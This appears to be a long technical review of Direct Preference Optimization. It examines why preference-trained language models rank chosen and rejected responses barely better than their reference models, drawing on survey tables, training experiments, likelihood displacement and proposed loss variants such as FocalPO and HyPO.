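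It is also doubtful that language models meet the third assumption, although Mohri and Zhong argue that they do because they compute continuous functions. But Mohri and Zhong also prove that driving the DPO loss to zero brings the ranking error to zero under three conditions: the set of pairs is finite and has unanimous, non-contradictory labels, some policy ranks every pair correctly, and the model can multiply its logits (the raw scores from which it computes probabilities) by any positive number. Under these conditions, driving the loss to zero also corrects the policy's own ranking, since a loss near zero meets every threshold in Theorem 4.1.

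A class that permits such scaling cannot be equicontinuous in the paper's sense, because if any policy in it distinguishes between two responses, scaling its logits makes the difference arbitrarily large. The negative and positive theorems therefore describe different classes of model, and which one applies depends on whether a model's reward differences have an upper limit. A full language model has no such limit in principle, but in practice a short training run, a low learning rate or an update confined to a few parameters imposes one, which makes the negative theorem relevant again.

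As a remedy, Mohri and Zhong propose requiring a margin $\gamma$. The loss becomes $-\log\sigma(m-\gamma)$, so a pair that is barely in the right order still has a high loss. In their structure-aware version, SA-DPO, the required margin grows with the difference in meaning between the responses, so responses that mean nearly the same thing need almost none. On UltraFeedback with Llama 3 8B, standard DPO ordered most test pairs correctly despite having no general guarantee, with an accuracy of 76.6% on pairs with clearly different responses and 71.6% on more similar ones. SA-DPO improved these modestly, to 79.0% and 73.4%. The gain was larger on the most ambiguous fifth of pairs, where accuracy rose from 59% to 70%.

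Their test on 100 near-synonymous pairs is harder to interpret. DPO's loss stalled at 0.17 while SA-DPO's fell to 0.003, but a loss of 0.17 corresponds to a margin of about 1.7, which is enough to rank a pair correctly. Also, the SA-DPO loss becomes the ordinary DPO loss as the distance between responses goes to zero, so some other feature of the set-up probably accounts for much of the difference.

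A margin chosen for semantic distance does nothing in particular for the policy's own ranking, because the obstacle there is $c$. The margin that would remove it is $\gamma=\beta c$, set separately for each pair. Substituting it into the shifted loss gives

$$-\log\sigma(m-\beta c)=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

This loss is at most 0.693 exactly when the policy ranks the pair correctly, however the reference model ranks it. The formula no longer includes the reference model, so it also lacks the KL penalty meant to keep the policy close to its starting point.

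## How released models rank preferred and rejected responses

Chen and colleagues also measured how publicly downloadable models rank responses in real preference data. They report testing 16 models, but their tables list 14, from GPT-2 (2019) to Gemma 7B (2024). Four of these had preference training. Zephyr 7B DPO, from Hugging Face, and Tulu 2 DPO 7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, used DPO, while Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat and Google's Gemma 7B IT used RLHF. The other ten are base models or models with only supervised fine-tuning, the kind used as reference models.

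The survey covers six datasets, with a random sample of 1,000 examples from each, and "preferred" means something different in each one:

- **HH-RLHF:** crowdworkers chose between two chatbot replies.
- **Stanford Human Preferences (SHP):** a Reddit response counts as preferred if it appeared later than the other and has more upvotes.
- **AlpacaFarm validation set:** four people voted on each pair.
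- **Synthetic Instruct GPT-J Pairwise:** both responses are machine-written.
- **StackExchange Preferences:** the order depends on upvotes and on which answer was selected.
- **UltraFeedback:** GPT-4 judged responses from four language models.

The table gives the length-normalized ranking accuracy first and the raw accuracy second, in percent, for the four preference-tuned models, their predecessors and GPT-2.

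| Model | HH-RLHF (test) | SHP (test) | AlpacaFarm | Synthetic GPT-J | StackExchange | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 49.9 / 46.0 | 40.6 / 23.9 | 50.2 / 40.2 | 81.5 / 65.9 | 29.5 / 21.0 | 2.1 / 1.4 |
| Zephyr 7B SFT | 49.5 / 46.2 | 43.9 / 23.5 | 54.5 / 41.5 | 94.3 / 78.9 | 32.2 / 22.3 | 2.7 / 1.5 |
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 50.9 / 46.5 | 42.5 / 23.4 | 54.3 / 42.1 | 95.1 / 79.6 | 33.0 / 22.3 | 3.5 / 1.8 |
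| Tulu 2 7B | 51.8 / 46.7 | 44.4 / 23.4 | 53.2 / 41.9 | 94.3 / 77.8 | 32.8 / 22.4 | 2.9 / 1.3 |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 51.4 / 46.1 | 45.3 / 23.4 | 53.4 / 42.1 | 94.4 / 77.7 | 32.5 / 22.1 | 2.7 / 1.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 52.1 / 46.3 | 44.9 / 23.8 | 53.0 / 42.1 | 93.6 / 77.9 | 33.0 / 22.6 | 2.7 / 1.7 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 52.0 / 46.2 | 43.9 / 23.1 | 53.4 / 40.2 | 94.5 / 75.4 | 32.1 / 22.1 | 2.5 / 1.2 |
| Gemma 7B | 51.9 / 46.5 | 43.0 / 24.2 | 53.6 / 40.4 | 93.1 / 76.9 | 31.2 / 22.4 | 2.6 / 1.5 |
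| Gemma 7B IT | 52.5 / 46.7 | 44.1 / 24.2 | 55.6 / 39.1 | 56.6 / 76.5 | 32.6 / 12.8 | 2.7 / 1.4 |

The very low UltraFeedback scores measure how often a model puts all four responses in the right order, not how often it ranks a pair correctly. Four responses have 24 possible orders, so guessing would succeed about 4% of the time. A model that swapped two neighbouring responses would rank five of the six pairs correctly and still score zero. The StackExchange scores use the same rule, although the caption of the survey's main chart mentions it only for UltraFeedback. Chance there depends on the number of answers per question, so 32% is not necessarily worse than guessing.

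The very high scores on Synthetic Instruct GPT-J have little to do with preference training. Llama 2 7B, a base model, ranks 93.6% of the pairs correctly, and GPT-2 ranks 81.5% correctly, probably because the rejected responses are less plausible text. Gemma 7B IT is the only larger model without a very high score. Its normalized score is 56.6%, compared with 93.1% for its base model. A formatting mismatch could cause this drop, because chat models are trained with special markers around each turn, and the survey doesn't mention using them when scoring responses.

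On the three remaining datasets, HH-RLHF, SHP and AlpacaFarm, the headline finding that most preference-tuned models rank fewer than 60% of pairs correctly holds up. The 14 normalized scores on the HH-RLHF test set run from 49.5% to 52.9%. With 1,000 pairs, the 95% margin of error is about 3 points either way, so none of these scores is clearly different from the 50% expected by chance.

### Before and after DPO

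Zephyr and Tulu 2 are the most informative models in the survey because their developers released the checkpoints from just before and just after DPO. Comparing these checkpoints shows that DPO barely changed how accurately either model ranked responses. On the HH-RLHF test set, Zephyr's normalized accuracy rose from 49.5% to 50.9%, while Tulu 2's fell from 51.8% to 51.4%. On AlpacaFarm, Zephyr's fell from 54.5% to 54.3%, while Tulu 2's rose from 53.2% to 53.4%.

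The pattern holds across all eight sets of scores in the survey, which also covers the training splits of HH-RLHF and SHP. Neither model's normalized accuracy changed by more than 1.4 points on any set. The average change was about +0.1 points for Zephyr and zero for Tulu 2. Raw scores changed by at most 0.7 points.

Comparing Llama 2 with Llama 2 Chat, or Gemma with Gemma IT, is less useful because each comparison starts from the base model and so combines the effects of supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. Accuracy on HH-RLHF barely differs within these pairs either.

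These totals could hide some changes in ranking, since a model that corrected 100 pairs and reversed 100 correct ones would have the same total as before. They also don't show whether DPO moved pairs in the right direction but not far enough to correct their ranking, as in the worked pair.

Zephyr and Tulu 2 were both trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, according to *RewardBench* (2024). HH-RLHF and AlpacaFarm therefore test whether the learned preferences carry over to other people's judgments, and a failure there is less surprising than a failure on the training data would be. On UltraFeedback, Zephyr's normalized score rose from 2.7% to 3.5% and Tulu 2's fell from 2.9% to 2.7%. These scores are weak evidence that DPO failed on the training data, because DPO trains on pairs and the survey required the full order of four responses.

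### Training splits and test splits

High scores on Synthetic Instruct GPT-J, StackExchange and UltraFeedback could reflect training on the test examples, because these datasets have only a training split and many developers do not document which preference data they used. This is less of a concern in this survey because most scores on these datasets are low, and where scores are high, base models score high too.

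A model can score differently on the training and test splits without having memorized any examples. GPT-2's normalized accuracy on SHP is 56.9% on the training split and 40.6% on the test split. OpenAI released GPT-2 three years before the dataset existed, so the 16-point difference must come from the examples. This difference is more than ten times the largest change that DPO produced in Zephyr or Tulu 2. It is therefore close to meaningless to compare different models' scores on different datasets, or to treat 50% as a natural baseline for a model that has learned nothing.

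### Longer chosen responses

Every raw score on HH-RLHF, SHP and AlpacaFarm is below 50%. Raw log-probability tends to be lower for longer responses, and the chosen response is usually the longer one, so these scores don't mean that the models prefer bad answers.

The raw scores also vary little across models. All 14 score between 45.5% and 46.7% on the HH-RLHF test set and between 23.1% and 24.8% on the SHP test set, though they range from GPT-2 to chatbots tuned by Meta and Google. The scores would be this close if every model always ranked the shorter response higher. Raw ranking accuracy on these datasets seems to mostly measure how often the chosen response is the shorter one, which preference training cannot change.

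Dividing each response's log-probability by its length raises ranking accuracy to around 50% on HH-RLHF and AlpacaFarm. However, Meng and colleagues found that the average log-probability per token still correlates with response length in models trained with DPO, so length may partly explain a normalized accuracy slightly above or below 50%.

Datasets with different length patterns give different results. *RewardBench* uses pairs in which the chosen response is about as long as the rejected one or shorter. It scores 14 DPO-trained models by the policy's probabilities without the reference model, which measures ranking accuracy. The models' averages ranged from 59.6% to 66.8%. Tulu 2 DPO 7B reached 61.3%, compared with 42.1% on AlpacaFarm without length normalization and 53.4% with it. It is unclear whether the RewardBench scores are length-normalized, and some of its pairs compare a much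 stronger model's response with a weaker one's, so length is probably not the only reason for the difference. There are also no scores for the same models before DPO, so it is unclear how much of the 61.3% came from preference training.

*RM-Bench* (2024), another benchmark for reward models, controls for style more tightly. Each correct and incorrect answer comes in three versions: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown. The benchmark compares every version of the correct answer with every version of the incorrect one. Four Tulu 2.5 models, each trained with DPO on a different preference dataset, scored between 44.6% and 54.4% without the reference model, with an average of 50.1%.

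The design pulls such scores toward 50%, so they are not clear confirmation that the policies cannot rank responses. A model that simply favours short text is right when the correct answer is the shorter one and wrong when it is the longer one, and these results cancel in the average. The score on pairs of the same style would be more informative, but the comparison of models with and without their references includes only the average.

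### The alignment gap

The alignment gap is the idealized ranking accuracy minus the observed ranking accuracy. Chen and colleagues computed it on AlpacaFarm because that dataset has four votes per pair, which give at least a rough estimate of what share of people prefer each response. They left out pairs with tied votes.

The ideal also depends on $\beta$, which they did not know for every model, so they tried 0.01, 0.1, 1, 5 and 10 and reported the lowest, median and highest ideal. The table shows these three values in percent and the gap between the observed accuracy and the median ideal in percentage points.

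| Model | Observed, normalized | Ideal, normalized | Gap | Observed, raw | Ideal, raw | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 54 | 86 / 98 / 100 | 44 | 42 | 90 / 99 / 100 | 57 |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 53 | 87 / 97 / 100 | 44 | 42 | 91 / 99 / 100 | 57 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 53 | 87 / 97 / 100 | 44 | 40 | 91 / 99 / 100 | 59 |
| Gemma 7B IT | 54 | 73 / 73 / 97 | 19 | 40 | 67 / 93 / 100 | 53 |

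The gaps range from 19 to 59 points, but the only small one is Gemma's normalized gap. For the other three models, the gap is at least 44 points. Uncertainty about $\beta$ does not account for the gaps, because even the lowest ideal accuracies exceed the observed accuracies by 19 to 51 points. A smaller $\beta$ always raises the ideal accuracy, so the median corresponds to $\beta=1$. At DPO's usual value of 0.1, the ideal accuracy would lie between the median and the maximum, and the gap would be slightly larger.

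However, the raw ideals are hard to reconcile with the formula that should produce them. At $\beta=10$, perfect training shifts the log-probability gap of even a unanimous pair by only 0.69 nats, when the dissenting share is set to 0.001 instead of zero. Zephyr's reference model ranks 41.5% of the pairs correctly. To reach the reported minimum of 90%, it would have to misrank nearly half of all pairs by less than 0.69 nats over the whole response. That would be very unusual, since a single extra token often lowers a response's log-probability by more than that. A numerical error may have inflated the raw ideals.

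The normalized ideals are more plausible values, because 0.69 nats is a large difference between two per-token averages. But the calculation puts those averages into a formula derived for totals. Ordinary DPO shifts the difference between the two totals, and over a 70-token response a shift of 0.69 nats is only about 0.01 per token. The normalized ideal therefore applies to a length-normalized form of preference training, whereas Zephyr and Tulu 2 were trained with ordinary DPO.

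Even if calculated correctly, the ideal ranking accuracy would be that of a model trained perfectly on the AlpacaFarm pairs themselves. Zephyr and Tulu 2 were trained on UltraFeedback instead, so the gap between their actual and ideal accuracy combines a failure to learn the preferences in their training data with a failure to generalize to a new dataset with different raters. For Llama 2 Chat and Gemma IT, Meta and Google did not release the fine-tuned checkpoints from which preference training began, so some other model must have been used as the reference.

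A more careful calculation would probably still show a substantial gap between ideal and actual ranking accuracy. At $\beta=0.1$, perfect training should correct many rankings, but the released models rank pairs almost exactly as they did before DPO. The size of the gap is much less certain than it appears in the table, though. Comparing checkpoints before and after DPO gives better evidence because it doesn't depend on an estimate of ideal accuracy.

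### Fluency, wording and preference

One objection to all these figures is that a response's probability was never meant to measure its quality. Probability also depends on how long the response is, how conventional its phrasing is, and how many other ways there are to say the same thing. A model can recommend a particular book in thousands of wordings, and each one gets only a small part of the total probability. A curt refusal has far fewer common wordings, so one specific refusal can be more probable than any specific recommendation even if the model usually recommends the book.

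Chen and colleagues don't offer ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. They point out that a strong preference classifier might rank responses perfectly and still write badly. They study ranking accuracy partly because researchers designed many preference-learning methods to raise it.

I think the objection is right about the levels and mostly wrong about the changes.

A score of 42% or 53% on AlpacaFarm is weak evidence by itself of whether a model has learned what people want. But Zephyr SFT and Zephyr DPO ranked the same kind of pairs, with the same lengths and wordings, so length and wording have little effect on the comparison between them. The comparison shows that DPO did not move enough probability to change the order of the responses.

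DPO may still have taught the models something. On *RewardBench*, Tulu 2 DPO 7B scores 76.1% with its reference model and 61.3% without it, so the change in probabilities from the reference model to the DPO model carries information about preferences that the DPO model's probabilities alone do not show.

### Newer models

The survey's models date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have changed their preference data since. Nobody appears to have published ranking accuracies for Tulu 3, OLMo 2 or Olmo 3, the Allen Institute's later open models. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that using better models to write the responses in its preference pairs gave DPO no gain over the OLMo 2 data, probably because the rejected responses had become too good. Pairs with a larger contrast in quality worked much better. Such pairs may also be easier to rank, though length remains a problem because the chosen response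 is still the longer one in much of the unfiltered data.

Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) made the closest recent measurement in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, but they tested models they had trained themselves, not released ones. They collected five responses to each prompt from Qwen and Llama chat models, ranked them with a reward model, and discarded prompts where any two neighbouring scores were close. This left 1,675 prompts for training and 369 for testing, with ten pairs per test prompt. They then trained base models for one epoch at $\beta=0.1$ and measured length-normalized accuracy on the test pairs.

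The paper's main baseline is PL-DPO, an extension of DPO that learns from a whole ranking. It raised accuracy from 48.6% to 52.2% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 67.9% to 68.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. For ordinary DPO, the paper reports only a rank correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement with the reward model's order and 0 means none. The correlation rose from −0.04 to 0.04 for the smaller model and from 0.44 to 0.45 for the larger one.

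This test is fairer than the survey in one respect, since the training and test pairs come from the same source, but the results still look similar. Preference training improved the ranking slightly, while the choice of base model made a difference of almost 20 points. Part of that difference may be an artifact of the data. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct wrote one of the five responses to each prompt, and before filtering its response ranked last about 80% of the time. The 1.5B base model may assign these responses high probability because a related model wrote them.

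Haldar and colleagues got larger gains from their new objectives, which raised ranking accuracy to 56.6% with the 1.5B model and 70.0% with the 7B model. The 1.5B model stayed fairly close to chance with the best method they tried, even though they had selected pairs with clear differences in quality.

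## Training experiments: which rankings DPO corrects

Zephyr and Tulu 2 trained on UltraFeedback, but the survey tested them mostly on other datasets, so their flat ranking accuracy left open whether DPO reorders the pairs it trains on. To test this, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B (an open model built for research) and Llama 2 7B, then ran DPO on each with HH-RLHF, using three random seeds per model. GPT-2 and Pythia trained for five epochs and Llama 2 for one.

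### Following 1,000 training pairs

The experiments tracked 1,000 randomly chosen training pairs during DPO and sorted them into four groups by whether the reference model and the current policy each ranked the pair correctly. In the Pythia run reported in most detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially wrong pairs when validation loss was lowest. Before fine-tuning, Pythia 2.8B ranks 46.6% of HH-RLHF training pairs correctly. If the fine-tuned reference model is similar, about 530 of the 1,000 pairs start out wrong and DPO corrects at most 53, which raises ranking accuracy by about five percentage points at most. Any correct pairs that DPO reverses reduce that gain.

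The loss fell steadily throughout training. Margins grew both on pairs the model already ranked correctly and on pairs it continued to rank incorrectly, so DPO was improving the incorrect pairs but not enough to reorder them. The survey of released models could not show this. Losses rose only on pairs that went from correct to incorrect. This is true by definition, because the model's preference for the chosen response in such a pair has weakened relative to the reference model's, which makes the margin negative and puts the loss above its starting value of 0.693.

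Gopalan and colleagues use their one-parameter policy to show how preference training can produce a wrong order. They trained it on 60 comparisons, 50 of them between $a_1$ and $a_3$. The three responses started with equal probabilities. After DPO, $a_1$ had 47%, $a_2$ had 21% and $a_3$ had 32%, so the best response, $a_2$, ranked last. IPO also ranked it last. In a large model, too, an update for one pair changes the probabilities of other responses, but nobody has shown that this explains the reversals in the Pythia run.

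Poor generalization cannot explain the uncorrected rankings, because the 1,000 pairs come from the training set. But most GPT-2 and Pythia runs reached their lowest validation loss at the end of the first epoch, when the model had trained on each pair only once. The uncorrected rankings in those runs therefore don't show that the model was unable to fit the pairs.

The later epochs suggest that it can. Ranking accuracy improved substantially, but only long after the validation loss had begun to rise. By then the policy was probably memorizing individual preference labels, much as the theory of single labels predicts. Chen and colleagues conclude that the DPO objective is ill-suited to producing high ranking accuracy. It is safer to conclude only that DPO corrects few rankings if training stops where validation loss is lowest, as a careful practitioner would stop it.

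The experiment covers one dataset and no model larger than 7 billion parameters. The largest model trained for only one epoch, so its results are little evidence of what happens after overfitting. The counts also use total log-probability, which makes pairs with a long chosen response hard to correct regardless of their quality.

### The hardest pairs

Chen and colleagues also plotted each pair's loss at the best checkpoint against $c$, the rejected response's lead under the reference model. Most of the pairs that the trained policy ranked correctly were ones that the reference model had already ranked correctly. The loss threshold from Theorem 4.1 separates correctly ranked pairs from incorrectly ranked ones exactly, but this is guaranteed because the theorem is an identity.

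They published some of the pairs with Pythia's loss on each, averaged over three seeds. The last column below gives the margin that would produce that average loss.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | $c$ | Loss | Implied margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A long paragraph on comparing VPN services | "You're welcome." | 457.6 | 3.05 | −3.0 |
| A long list of bath toys | A shorter paragraph about one toy | 423.4 | 2.2 | −2.1 |
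| A long explanation of brainwashing | A brief, unfinished reply | 418.7 | 0.95 | −0.5 |
| A joke about a "dumpster fire piano" | A warning about damaging the piano | 0.26 | 0.86 | −0.3 |
| A vague reply about holidays in Austria | The user's question, repeated | 0.28 | 0.19 | 1.6 |
| A detailed answer on receptionists' skills | A more hedged answer | 0.45 | 0.16 | 1.8 |

At $\beta=0.1$, correcting the rankings of the last two pairs required a loss below about 0.67, which training easily reached. Correcting the VPN pair would have required a loss of about $10^{-20}$. Even at $\beta=0.01$, the smallest value in the hyperparameter search, the threshold for that pair would be 0.01.

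The value of $c$ for the VPN pair is believable. The chosen response runs to about 150 words, so 457.6 nats is about 3 nats per word, which is ordinary for fluent text from a small model. At the other extreme, one "easy" pair has $c=-675.9$, and its rejected response is "What is a twice-baked potato?" That would require a log-probability of about −135 per word, which no working language model would assign to such a plain question, so either the published number or the published text must be wrong.

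### Whether the order should change

In the VPN conversation, the user has just said they will check a review site. "You're welcome." is a reasonable, if curt, reply. One crowdworker's choice is weak evidence that nearly everyone would prefer the paragraph.

Even if everyone did, the paragraph would still be only one of very many good long answers. The policy could rank it above "You're welcome." only by memorizing it nearly word for word or by giving the short reply almost no probability, and neither would help users much.

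The RLHF objective supports leaving the order unchanged. At $\beta=0.01$, the optimal policy would put the paragraph first only if at least 99% of raters preferred it, and at $\beta=0.1$, only if fewer than about one in $10^{20}$ disagreed. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) bases its criticism of DPO on such cases, where the RLHF optimum still ranks the rejected response higher but the DPO loss on a single preference label keeps pushing the policy toward the chosen one. Stopping training early in these cases keeps the policy closer to the RLHF optimum than fully minimizing the DPO loss would.

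The loss of 3.05 is harder to justify because the pair started at 0.693, so training made it worse. The margin of −3 implies that only 5% of raters would prefer the paragraph. The other two hard pairs also moved in the wrong direction. The implicit reward itself is wrong for these pairs, and neither length nor the KL penalty justifies the error.

A small loss of probability per word could cause this. At $\beta=0.1$, a margin of −3 means the paragraph lost 30 nats relative to the short reply, or about 0.2 nats per word. If training made this style of text slightly less likely, a 150-word response would lose far more in total than a two-word one. Nobody has tested this explanation on the VPN pair, but there is good evidence that DPO often makes chosen responses less likely.

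### When the chosen response becomes less likely

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term *likelihood displacement* for a drop in the average log-probability of the chosen responses during preference training, even as the loss falls. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

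Their simplest experiment trains on one prompt with one-token answers. The prompt asks whether the model agrees with a statement, and DPO trains it to prefer one answer to another, such as "No" to "Never". In OLMo-1B, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Training Llama 3 8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" reduced the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39 and made "No" and "Never" more likely. Both reductions are the largest seen during training, averaged over ten prompts. Displacement also occurred with IPO, which uses a different loss, and in models that had not first been fine-tuned.

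The explanation lies in how a language model computes probabilities. It summarizes the text so far as a hidden vector and gives each token $z$ a score, the inner product of that vector with the token's own vector $\mathbf{W}_z$. For one-token answers, the DPO gradient moves the hidden vector in the direction $\mathbf{W}_{y_w}-\mathbf{W}_{y_l}$. Up to a term that is the same for all other tokens, the log-probability of any such token then changes in proportion to

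$$\langle \mathbf{W}_z,\ \mathbf{W}_{y_w}-\mathbf{W}_{y_l}\rangle$$

If the two answers are similar, subtraction removes most of what they share, and the remaining direction may have little to do with the chosen answer.

Suppose the vectors for "No" and "Never" differ only along one axis, from disagreement to agreement. "Never" is at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1, so moving from "Never" to "No" also means moving toward "Yes". Each step of size 1 in that direction adds 1 to the score of "Yes" and subtracts 1 from "No" and 2 from "Never". If the scores start at 3 for "No" and 1 for each of the others, the probabilities change as follows.

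| Steps | No | Never | Yes | Log-ratio of No to Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.7% | 10.7% | 10.7% | 2 |
| 1 | 48.8% | 2.4% | 48.8% | 3 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 0.2% | 87.9% | 4 |

The margin improves at every step and the policy always ranks the pair correctly, but it ends up answering "Yes".

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $\mathbf{H}_w$ be the sum of the hidden vectors from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and $\mathbf{H}_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. The score is

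$$\text{CHES}=\langle \mathbf{H}_w,\mathbf{H}_l\rangle-\lVert \mathbf{H}_w\rVert^2$$

and a higher value predicts more displacement. They tested the prediction by training three models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. In every model, sets with higher scores produced larger falls in the chosen responses' log-probability, while sets with low scores produced rises. Edit distance, an earlier candidate that counts differences in the text, did not predict displacement.

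Displacement in safety training can make a model refuse fewer unsafe prompts. The researchers had Gemma 2B IT and Llama 3 8B Instruct each write two answers to unsafe prompts, labelled refusals as preferable, and trained each model on its own pairs. For over 70% of prompts, both answers were refusals, so a separate reward model chose between them. DPO cut the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, and results on test prompts were similar. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores raised refusal rates. Adding a fine-tuning term to the loss also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less. The experiment is deliberately narrow, and the researchers do not claim that displacement is usually harmful, since DPO has improved many chat models.

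### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, explain the falling probabilities by following the effect of a single update. Their approximation, as *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) restates it, is

$$\Delta\log\pi(y\mid x')\approx-\eta\,\mathcal{A}(x')\,\mathcal{K}(x',x)\,\mathcal{G}(x,y)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. $\mathcal{G}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores on the training example. $\mathcal{K}$ measures how strongly a change for prompt $x$ carries over to prompt $x'$, and $\mathcal{A}$ converts changes in scores into changes in log-probability.

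They use this framework to describe a "squeezing effect", in which running DPO for too long makes even the desired responses less likely. The effect comes from the softmax. When an update pushes down a rejected token that already has almost no probability, and the scores can move independently, every other token's log-probability changes by about $\eta\,(\pi_j-\sum_k\pi_k^2)$. This shifts probability towards tokens the model already favoured. For example, if the other three tokens have probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%, the sum is 0.665, so the 80% token gains probability and the other two lose it, even though no label marked them as rejected.

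In DPO, the push toward the chosen response cancels this effect wherever both responses share the same preceding text. After they diverge, the rejected response's text receives only the downward push, and shared weights spread the result to other contexts. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, attributes the problem to an oversized gradient on "easy negatives" rather than to preference optimization itself. Easy negatives are rejected responses to which the model already assigns low probability.

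CHES identifies pairs whose responses the model represents similarly, while squeezing is worst when the rejected response is already implausible. A dataset can contain both kinds of pairs, so removing the similar ones would not necessarily prevent every fall in probability.

### How displacement differs from a ranking failure

A ranking failure occurs when the rejected response is more likely than the chosen one, while displacement occurs when the chosen response becomes less likely during training. Razin and colleagues call the two related but distinct, and note that in their experiments the chosen response often stayed more likely than the rejected one. The model that switched from "No" to "Yes" would count as a success under ranking accuracy.

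They also tend to affect different kinds of pairs. The hard pairs on Chen and colleagues' list have long chosen responses, whereas pairs with high CHES scores often have rejected responses longer than the chosen ones. Judging by its response lengths, the VPN pair should have a low CHES score, and its own updates should make the paragraph more likely. If the paragraph did lose probability, updates on other pairs were probably responsible.

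Researchers have tried to prevent displacement by changing the divergence that keeps the policy close to its reference. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) proves that, for divergences that average a function $f(t)$ of the ratio $t=\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, avoiding displacement requires $f$ to have its minimum at $t\ge 1$. The usual KL penalty doesn't meet this condition, because it uses $t\log t$, whose minimum is at about 0.37. The paper's alternative, SquaredPO, reduced displacement in experiments, though meeting the condition may not be enough to prevent it. Changing the divergence in this way doesn't make the policy rank a pair correctly when the reference ranks it badly wrong.

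### Losses that treat wrongly ranked pairs differently

Two later methods respond directly to the ranking failure, and they appear to give opposite advice.

*FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the weight of pairs that the model ranks incorrectly, on the grounds that DPO rarely corrects them. If $p=\sigma(m)$ is the preference probability implied by the margin, the loss is $-p^{\gamma}\log p$ with $\gamma=0.05$. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model judges responses, the length-controlled win rate rose from 48.2% with DPO to 54.7% with FocalPO for Llama 3 8B Instruct, and from 20.6% to 22.5% for Mistral 7B.

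This is weak evidence for ignoring misranked pairs. FocalPO identifies wrong pairs by implicit reward, while Chen and colleagues' result concerns the policy's probabilities. The FocalPO paper describes that result as a failure to correct errors the implicit reward model made before training, but every implicit reward is zero before training. The reweighting is also slight. The weight in FocalPO's gradient formula is highest at a margin of about −2.2, so a pair misordered by that much still counts for more than a pair with a margin of zero.

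Liu and colleagues also tried a version of the loss that emphasizes wrongly ranked pairs, and it did worse than DPO. But this version multiplies the loss by $1-p$, which halves it at a margin of zero, whereas the version favouring correctly ranked pairs reduces it there by only 3%. The two versions therefore differ in how strongly they reweight the loss as well as in which pairs they favour.

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, strengthen the training signal on pairs that the reference ranks wrongly. They call DPO's problem "premature satisfaction" because the gradient shrinks once the policy favors the chosen response more than the reference does, even if the policy still prefers the rejected response. Their method, HyPO, leaves the loss unchanged when $c\le 0$ and treats $c$ as zero when it is positive. For a wrongly ranked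 pair, this is equivalent to subtracting $\beta c$ from the DPO margin, so the loss depends only on the policy's own log-ratio. With true rater shares, the optimum then puts the chosen response first whenever a majority prefers it.

In the worked example, training cut the rejected response's lead from 20 nats to 10. DPO gives this pair a gradient weight of 0.27, and HyPO gives it 0.73. FocalPO would treat the pair as correctly ranked because its implicit reward margin is positive. HyPO and FocalPO therefore conflict less than they seem to, since they define a wrongly ranked pair differently.

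Yuan and colleagues report that HyPO achieved an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, another judged benchmark. They also find that a better reference model only partly solves the problem, since a Llama 3 8B reference trained on preferences with SimPO still misranked about 45% of UltraFeedback training pairs. The benchmark gains do not show that HyPO corrected those rankings, because a stronger gradient on nearly half the data could improve responses in other ways.

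Difficult pairs may also need a different kind of training signal. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against discarding them and reports better results on UltraFeedback than two losses designed to prevent displacement. In *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) use ambiguous pairs as comparison signals about an underlying objective instead of fitting a margin to each one.

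HyPO's approach suits pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly for no good reason, but $c$ alone does not identify those pairs. On the VPN pair, HyPO's gradient would stay near full strength until the policy had nearly erased the 457.6-nat lead that "You're welcome." has over the preferred response, which is one particular paragraph.

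## Ranking accuracy and the quality of generated text

DPO can improve a model's responses, at least as scored by an automated judge, with little change in its ranking accuracy. Meng and colleagues trained Mistral 7B by the same steps as Zephyr and measured its win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's response to a baseline's. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo is both the judge and the baseline, DPO raised the length-corrected win rate from 8.4% to 15.1%. In the survey of released models, DPO changed Zephyr's own normalized ranking accuracy by at most 1.4 points on any dataset. It is less clear whether a model that ranked pairs better would also write better.

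### Win rate during a DPO run

Chen and colleagues followed a Pythia 2.8B model from the start of DPO to the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. At each checkpoint they computed the ranking accuracy and had the model answer 500 prompts from the training set. AlpacaEval's automatic judge, using GPT-4, compared the answers with the reference model's. They also recorded how far the weights had moved from their starting values.

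Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first. As the weights moved further from their starting values, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. The loss on test data was still falling, so this was not overfitting in the usual sense. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss would have selected a model that had a lower win rate than an earlier one.

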